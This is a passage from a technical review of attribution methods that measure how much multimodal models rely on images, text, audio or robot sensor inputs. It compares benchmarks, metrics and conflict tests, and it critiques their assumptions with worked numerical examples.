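When Hasić and colleagues flagged inputs that ranked in the most unusual 10%, CMA caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the groups were small, with at most 15 inputs each for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. With ten normal X-rays, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

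The X-ray test also suited the method because the reports normally received 71.7% of the attribution, which made a shortcut in the image easy to notice. A shortcut in the reports might have left the shares almost unchanged. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut can also go undetected because it becomes part of the model's usual profile. Their reference groups of 200 digit inputs and 100 X-rays contained only four examples of each type of shortcut.

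### DocXEval's ranking of thirteen methods

DocXEval, the comparison by Saifullah and colleagues, covers 13 methods, 8 datasets and 4 models. It uses real document tasks, for which the correct attributions are unknown, so it evaluates the methods with 17 metrics instead. Some metrics test formal properties such as completeness, and others test faithfulness. The rest measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few parts of the input and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly.

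Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention (the weights with which a transformer mixes information between tokens) did well most consistently. After also inspecting individual explanations, Saifullah and colleagues judged occlusion the most reliable. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and DeepLIFT ranked lowest on most metrics. KernelSHAP did well on completeness but poorly on the other criteria. Saifullah and colleagues attribute its poor results to using only 200 samples for inputs that can have hundreds or thousands of parts. KernelSHAP and gradient times input are the only methods that also appear in the benchmark with digits, and neither did well in either comparison.

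Many of the differences in rank were not statistically significant. Two of the faithfulness metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, hardly distinguished the methods, and Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable.

The three leading methods disagree about which modality matters. The table shows the image's share of the top 10% of attributions for LayoutLMv3, the only one of the four models that takes an image.

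| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP (types of scanned document) | 18% | 59% | 83% |
| Tobacco3482 (types of scanned document) | 74% | 53% | 100% |
| DocLayNet (types of document) | 31% | 70% | 98% |
| CORD (labelling words on receipts) | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 0% | 3% | 28% |

On RVL-CDIP, occlusion and attention indicate that the model relies mainly on the image, but integrated gradients attribute 55% to the text, 21% to the layout and only 18% to the image. A fixed correction for a bias towards text wouldn't remove this disagreement, because on Tobacco3482 integrated gradients attribute 74% to the image, more than occlusion does.

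Attention only weakly supports occlusion's result. LayoutLMv3 has no separate attention scores for layout or word position, so these can't take any of the top places, and more are left for text and image. Attention also gives the image about 30% on the last two datasets, where it hardly matters according to both other methods.

Saifullah and colleagues advise relying on a method with established faithfulness, and suggest occlusion. The weight this advice deserves depends on how the metrics work.

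### How far the metrics favour occlusion

One of the metrics, faithfulness estimation, is the correlation between each part's attribution $a_k$ and the drop in the target score when the baseline replaces that part alone:

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a_k,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})\big).$$

Feature ablation, one of the 13 methods, replaces one part at a time and uses the drop in score as the attribution. With the same parts and baselines, its correlation is 1 by construction. Occlusion differs only in that the windows it replaces can overlap and cover several words, so its correlation should be close to 1. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects more generally that a metric of this kind is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are.

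Saifullah and colleagues consider seven of the nine faithfulness metrics usable. All seven replace parts of the input, using the same baselines as the attributions. Occlusion and feature ablation had their largest leads on faithfulness estimation and monotonicity correlation. These two metrics replace single parts or small groups, which makes them the most similar to occlusion and feature ablation themselves.

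The ranking is at most partly circular. Raw attention scored among the best methods on faithfulness although it removes no input, and KernelSHAP did badly although it does remove input. Some metrics also remove many parts together, and attributions measured one part at a time don't necessarily predict the combined effect. Occlusion probably deserves a high rank, but its lead over methods that don't remove input is doubtful.

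Using the same baselines for occlusion and for the evaluation metric is a particular problem when measuring modality shares. If the replacement patches disrupt the model, occlusion overstates the image's share, and a metric that uses the same patches makes that share look correct. Scoring every method with a second set of baselines would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

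### Validating a method before using it

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any attribution method on models that are certain to use known features. For a modality share, the steps could be:

1. Fix the target score, baselines, pooling rule and number of samples, and use the same settings throughout.
2. Train one copy of the model on data where only the image predicts the label, and another where only the text does. With real data, assign the labels at random and plant a cue that matches them. If retraining the model would take too much compute, train a small classifier on its internal representation, as Hasić and colleagues did.
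3. Plant a different cue for each class. If only positive examples have a stamp, a negative prediction depends on its absence. Masking can hide a stamp but can't create one, so a perturbation method may give the image no credit for that prediction.
4. Check the reliance without using attributions. Accuracy should be near 100% with the cue and at chance without it, and swapping the other modality should hardly change the output.
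5. Compute the shares for both copies, and count how often the right modality has the larger one. A method has to do well on both copies to beat the rule that always gives the same answer.
6. Train a third copy that needs a cue from each modality, for example with an exclusive-or rule, to see whether the method separates interaction from the modalities' own effects.
7. Repeat the test with other random seeds, weaker cues and a second set of baselines.

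*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) argues that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real model may combine its inputs in ways that the copies don't. If a method overstates one modality by a constant amount, its shares may still be useful for comparing inputs to the same model, for example to detect shortcuts, but a share above 50% no longer shows that the model relies more on that modality.

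The real model needs a separate check. For the disagreement over RVL-CDIP, a researcher could compute the four coalition scores for each document, treating the page image as one player and the text with its layout and positions as the other. These scores don't depend on how any method pools its attributions.

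## Measuring modality use in models that generate text or actions

A classifier gives one score per class, so it is easy to say which number an explanation should explain. A model that writes its answer produces one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. Each token has its own target score, and each token after the first has an extra input, the text the model has already written.

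Most methods feed the model's original answer back to it with parts of the input masked and record how the probability of each token changes. They keep the answer fixed because the model may write a different sentence of a different length if it answers again with the picture masked, and the two answers then can't be compared token by token. Feeding the model a fixed answer is called teacher forcing. It requires the probabilities of tokens that the model might no longer choose, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

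### Which tokens to count

Suppose a model answers a question about a car with "It is white", and masking gives these effects on two of the tokens:

| Token | Effect of image | Effect of text | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| "white" | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The image's share is 80% if we count only "white". Adding up the effects over both tokens gives 8.1 out of 11, or 74%, while averaging the two tokens' shares gives 45%. More words like "is" in the answer would lower the average further but barely change the share from the summed effects.

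Two adaptations of MM-SHAP, which adds up the absolute Shapley values of words and patches, combine contributions across output tokens differently. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, scale the contributions to each output token to the same total and then average over the tokens. They expect all tokens to be equally important, but acknowledge that they can't show this rule is best. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, add up changes in the tokens' logits without rescaling, so tokens with larger changes count for more.

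The two versions also take absolute values at different points. The 2024 version averages signed values first, so if a patch raises one word's score and lowers another's by the same proportion, its contributions cancel. Both contributions count in the audio version.

### Answers and explanations in vision-language models

Parcalabescu and Frank's 2022 study covered models that score captions or choose from a list. These models had text shares between 35% and 65%. The 2024 study applied the method to four 7-billion-parameter models that write their answers. The table shows the average text share on 100 questions from a visual question answering dataset, for the answer, for an explanation given afterwards, and for reasoning written before the answer.

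| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Text outweighed the image throughout, but less so in explanations than in answers. On VALSE, where the models had to pick the correct caption from two, the text share was even lower when they reasoned first. These models are now old, and the reasoning did not help them. BakLLaVA's accuracy on the questions fell from 72% to 31% when it reasoned first.

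The jump from about 50% to about 90% does not by itself show that newer models make little use of pictures, because the text input now includes phrases such as "The best short answer is:" and, in the caption task, both candidate captions. Masking this text can disrupt the form of the answer regardless of what the picture shows.

Parcalabescu and Frank see the gap between answers and explanations as an inconsistency, since the models use the image to explain decisions for which they barely used it. The difference in wording may account for much of the gap. Asked where a horse was, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. Its explanation had an image share of 36%, but it also described a rider, a buggy, several cars and traffic lights, which the question doesn't mention.

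### A low audio share

Morais and Fuentes compared two models on about 840 multiple-choice questions about music clips. They silenced short stretches of the recording and masked words in the question, with as many stretches as words.

| Model | Accuracy | Audio share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 0.23 |
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 0.50 |

The more accurate model, Qwen-Audio, had the lower audio share. It may make no use of the sound and get its answers right from the text alone. This is plausible because earlier work on the same benchmark found that replacing the audio with noise or silence barely changed accuracy, and that language models with no audio input did as well as audio models.

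The individual attributions suggest that Qwen-Audio did use the audio. In one clip, it correctly identified a bell as the sound effect. For the token "bell" in its answer, the positive audio attributions were concentrated where the bell rings, and the text attributions on the option that mentioned a bell. The same happened in other questions about a single sound. The audio attributions were much smaller than the text attributions, but they matched the timing of the sound. If the model had ignored the audio, they would have been near zero or unrelated to that timing. The evidence is limited to 13 questions, most of which the researchers found by searching for suitable keywords, and some strong attributions fell elsewhere, for example on a piano note.

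The audio share also depends on the task. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips, its audio share rose from 0.23 to 0.73. (The paper prints "0.73%", but the rise only makes sense if this is a fraction.) In a multiple-choice question, the model needs the audio only to help select one of the answers given in the text, whereas it has to get the content of a description from the recording.

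MU-LLaMA's even split is not evidence that it uses audio better. Its 30% accuracy is close to chance with four options. Its audio attributions were spread over the whole clip even when the question concerned one brief sound, and the negative attributions were as strong as the positive ones. Both increase the total because the measure sums absolute values. The stretches of audio may also have been too short to contain a recognisable sound, as the researchers acknowledge. With a ten-second clip and a 100-token question, each stretch lasts a tenth of a second.

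### Separating visual evidence from language priors

In a caption such as "A cat is perched on a banana tree", some words depend on the picture and others mostly on grammar and common phrasing. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) scores each word by how far the model's probabilities for the next token shift when the image is removed, divided by the total shift over all words. These scores rank the words within one answer, but they can't show whether the whole answer depended on the image, because they would be the same if every shift were ten times smaller.

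Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to comparing only the full image with no image. Their method, EAGLE, divides the picture into regions, typically 64, and adds them one at a time. At each step it picks the region that does most to make the chosen words probable when shown and improbable when withheld. For a token $y_t$, it then calculates an influence score from the probabilities $p_r$ after the first $r$ regions:

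$$I_t = \sum_{r} \left( p_r - \min_j p_j \right).$$

Suppose the probability of a word is 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 as five regions appear in turn. Comparing only the first and last values shows no effect, but the influence score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.3. A word whose probability stays at 0.3 scores 0. EAGLE treats a high score as reliance on visual evidence and a low one as reliance on language priors, meaning what the model expects from the text alone.

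Such rises and falls do occur. In one photograph, a fork partly covered a spoon, and the model InternVL3.5 failed to recognise the spoon. It identified the spoon correctly after Chen and colleagues removed the head of the fork from the image, so that part of the picture had been evidence against the right answer.

A low influence score is harder to interpret than a high one. EAGLE, like VTRACE, keeps the earlier words of the answer in place, so "bananas" can get a low score because "banana tree" appears earlier in the caption, even if the model got "banana tree" from the picture.

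The choice of tokens also affects tests of the method. In a test that restores image regions in order of importance, EAGLE's ranking beat the best competing method by 25% on captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The lead grew to 42% when only "sensitive" tokens were counted, meaning those that change markedly when the whole image is masked. That selection uses the same comparison with and without the image that the paper describes as unreliable, so it can miss words like the one in the example.

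### Earlier text as an input

Long responses make this problem worse. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured the attention from each generated token to the image, taking the highest value over all layers and attention heads as an upper bound. In every model and benchmark tested, this attention was strong for the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while the models relied increasingly on their own earlier text.

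Less direct attention to the picture doesn't necessarily mean it has less influence, because the earlier text may describe it. VTRACE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, follows contributions through the reasoning. In their example, a photograph of an officer in a cap, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when they counted only direct contributions to the answer. It rose to 51st when they followed the single strongest path through the reasoning, and to 2nd when they added up all paths. Its influence had passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

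A modality's share of a prediction depends on whether the model's own words count as text. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 4 with both the picture and the written reasoning, still 4 if either is removed, and 0 if both are removed. Shapley values give 2 to each. If the reasoning counts as text, the image's share is 50%. If a method traces the reasoning back to the picture it describes, the image's share is 100%. Both shares are defensible. The first measures what the model was using when it wrote the answer, and the second measures where the information came from.

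Another way to measure the image's total effect is to mask it before the model starts writing, let the model produce new reasoning, and compare the final answers. The difference between the answers includes the effects of any changes the image makes to the reasoning. It also includes random variation between responses, so this method requires repeated runs with and without the image.

### Cost

Holding the response fixed saves a lot of computation, because a single run then gives the probabilities of all its tokens. If the image and the prompt are the only two players, four runs are enough for a response of any length.

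Detailed attributions take far more computation. Parcalabescu and Frank needed about 7 minutes per example to compare an answer with its explanation, and 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at five resolutions. EAGLE's search over 64 regions takes 2,080 evaluations. For a caption by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it took 436 seconds and 18 GB of memory, while a gradient-based method took 63 seconds and 97 GB. VTRACE calculates the contributions between all pairs of tokens once and reuses them, so explaining every generated token instead of one passage raised its median time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

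### Dermatology cases through a commercial interface

Some commercial interfaces return the probabilities of the first token of an answer, which is enough if that token names the chosen option. Hasić and colleagues used these probabilities to test Qwen3.8 Omni Flash with their method, which replaces each input with an edited version. They gave the model 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a photograph, a written description and five possible answers. The target was the log-odds of the chosen option against the other four.

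| Length of description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The text share rose from 30% to 53% as the descriptions got longer, which makes sense if longer descriptions contain more diagnostic evidence. Across individual cases the association is modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Nobody knows how much the model relied on each input in these cases, so the data can't establish Hasić and colleagues' conclusion that their method measured the shift correctly. The groups also contain different patients, so the photographs may have been less informative where doctors wrote more. Shortening the descriptions of the same cases would be a better test.

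The interaction is also large, at roughly a third of the measured effect in each group.

### Robots: which input matters when

A robot policy produces a sequence of actions, and each action changes what its cameras see next. If the policy corrects itself a moment later, an input can therefore greatly alter the next movement without affecting whether the task succeeds. Kim and Park used success at the whole task as their target score. After replacing an input, they ran the simulation to the end, letting the robot's later actions and observations change as a result.

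For each of their 30 simulated tasks, they recorded one successful run of the policy OpenVLA-OFT and divided it into phases where the robot's movements changed. Each player in the Shapley calculation was one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera in phase 2. A task with five phases and four inputs has 20 players, so 128 random orders require 2,688 simulated runs for each type of replacement.

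The input with the largest contribution changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In tasks about spatial relations, the wrist camera mattered most early and the position of the robot's body mattered most later. In tasks defined by a goal, the written instruction mattered a lot at the start, and the wrist camera and body position became more important afterwards. Calculating one share per input for the whole task would average over these differences.

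The figure of 25 probably overstates how often one input replaces another in the lead. Kim and Park counted 92 changes in the leading input or inputs. In 55 of these, at least one input led both before and after the change, which can only happen with an exact tie. The estimates also contain sampling error, because they come from only 128 random orders and each run ends in either success or failure. When inputs have similar estimates, the lead can therefore change by chance.

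Ranking inputs by their effect on task success worked better than ranking them by their effect on the next action. Kim and Park tested each ranking by replacing its top-ranked inputs and measuring how much success fell, where a higher score means a better ranking. Their success-based ranking scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for the ranking by immediate change in action. A simpler method, which removes one input at a time and reruns the task, scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse, and it takes far fewer runs. However, it did worse than their ranking in the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs (0.017 against 0.104).

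They also report that some later inputs became 3.3 times as valuable when an earlier input was missing. They calculated this only for pairs with a negative interaction, where one input is by definition worth more without the other, so some increase was guaranteed.

### Do these models favour text?

Many papers say that multimodal language models favour text over other inputs. Part of the evidence comes from attention. In *When Language Overrules* (2025), the last two layers of Kimi-VL-A3B gave each text token 2.8 times as much attention as each image token, on average. But the inputs had far more image tokens, so the image still received 53% of the total attention. By this measure, text dominates only if attention is divided by the number of tokens.

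A more direct method is the conflict test, in which an experimenter supplies two inputs that support different answers and records which one the model follows. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) describes audio models as favouring a written prompt over contradictory sound. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, measured this with 57,602 conflicts in eight languages, telling the models to trust the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the text in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When a transcript replaced the audio, so that two texts conflicted, the figures were 1.6% and 0.9%.

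The comparison with the transcript is good evidence that the form of the input matters, since the words were the same. But both models followed the text in fewer than a quarter of the conflicts, so it doesn't show that text usually prevails. Describing the text in the prompt as deliberately corrupted also reduced the rate at which the models followed it by 80%.

The preference can reverse when the image is a picture of text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage, either as text or as a picture of the same text, that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Most models were slightly more likely to accept the passage when it was a picture. This preference for pictures was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while two LLaVA models consistently favoured text.

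Lee and colleagues also gave the models a text and an image that contradicted each other. On one dataset, 8 of the 13 models changed their preferred modality when the order of the two inputs was swapped, and 7 of those 8 favoured whichever came second. On a scale from −100 (always text) to 100 (always image), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 with the image first and 74 with the text first. A study that always put the image first would have found a strong preference for text in this model.

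Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, varied the task. In their arithmetic tests, the model receives one problem as a picture of text and a different problem as ordinary text. In 229 other tests, a chart and a written report support different answers to the same question. For each conflict $c$, they compare the probabilities of the text's answer $a_T$ and the image's answer $a_I$:

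$$m(c) = \frac{\log p(a_T \mid c)}{|a_T|} - \frac{\log p(a_I \mid c)}{|a_I|}.$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|a|$, reduces the advantage of short answers. A positive margin favours the text. They then blurred the image or corrupted the letters of the text, and measured how far the margin moved towards the undamaged source. The table shows the median difference between the two shifts, which is positive when the model reacted more to damaged text and negative when it reacted more to a damaged image.

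| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Arithmetic (SVAMP) | Charts and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

Five of the six models reacted more to damaged text on arithmetic, but all six reacted more to a damaged image on charts. The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each type of damage lowered accuracy, and when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also reacted more to damaged charts than to damaged reports, judging by their written answers.

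This is strong evidence against a fixed dependence on text, but it concerns shifts in preference, not the preference itself. Suppose the margin in favour of the text is 3 with clean inputs, 6 with a damaged image and 1 with damaged text. The shifts are 3 and 2, so the model reacts more to the damaged image, yet it favours the text in all three cases. The cause of the reversal is also unclear, because the two kinds of test differ in more than the task. The reports give the relevant number outright, while the model may have to locate and read it in a chart.

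The claim that these models favour text therefore holds only for some models, such as the LLaVA models in Lee and colleagues' tests, and for some tasks. For other models, the order of the inputs or the kind of evidence matters more than whether the evidence is text.

### What conflict tests and attributions can each show

A model can have a text share of 85% and still follow the image whenever the image and text conflict. Suppose a question and its instructions raise the logits of answers A and B by 10 each. The picture raises A by 3, and a caption raises B by 2. The logits are then 13 and 12, so the model gives the answer that the picture supports. An attribution for the logit of A assigns 10 to the text and 3 to the image, a text share of 77%. All of the text's contribution comes from the question and instructions, which don't favour either answer.

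A conflict test excludes the instructions because they are the same for both answers. It needs no baseline, since both sources remain in place, and it works with any model that returns an answer. But it shows only which modality prevailed, not by how much. If the caption in the example raised B by 3.1 instead of 2, the model would switch to B, although the balance between picture and caption would have moved only from 60/40 to 49/51. If many of a model's decisions are this close, swapping the positions of the inputs could completely change which modality it prefers, as it did for several models in Lee and colleagues' tests.

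Conflict tests also work only when each input could support an answer on its own. The question "What colour is the car?" contains no evidence about the colour, so the picture has nothing to contradict. If an answer requires both inputs, as when a caption names a person and the photograph shows what that person is holding, a conflict test doesn't measure how the model combines them. Attributions can be computed in both cases, and they can show a joint effect if they include a separate interaction term.

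Scores and behaviour can differ even on the same conflicts. The margin that Ghosh and colleagues measured agreed with the model's written answer in 75.4% of 26,893 arithmetic trials. They calculated it for an immediate answer without reasoning, so it may miss preferences that emerge only as the model writes. Their tests also forced a choice, so they don't show whether a model would have pointed out the contradiction if the prompt had allowed it.

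One can combine the two approaches by attributing the difference between the two answers' scores to the inputs. In the caption example, the instructions' contributions to the two scores cancel, the picture contributes +3, and the caption contributes −2. These numbers show which of the two had more influence and by how much.
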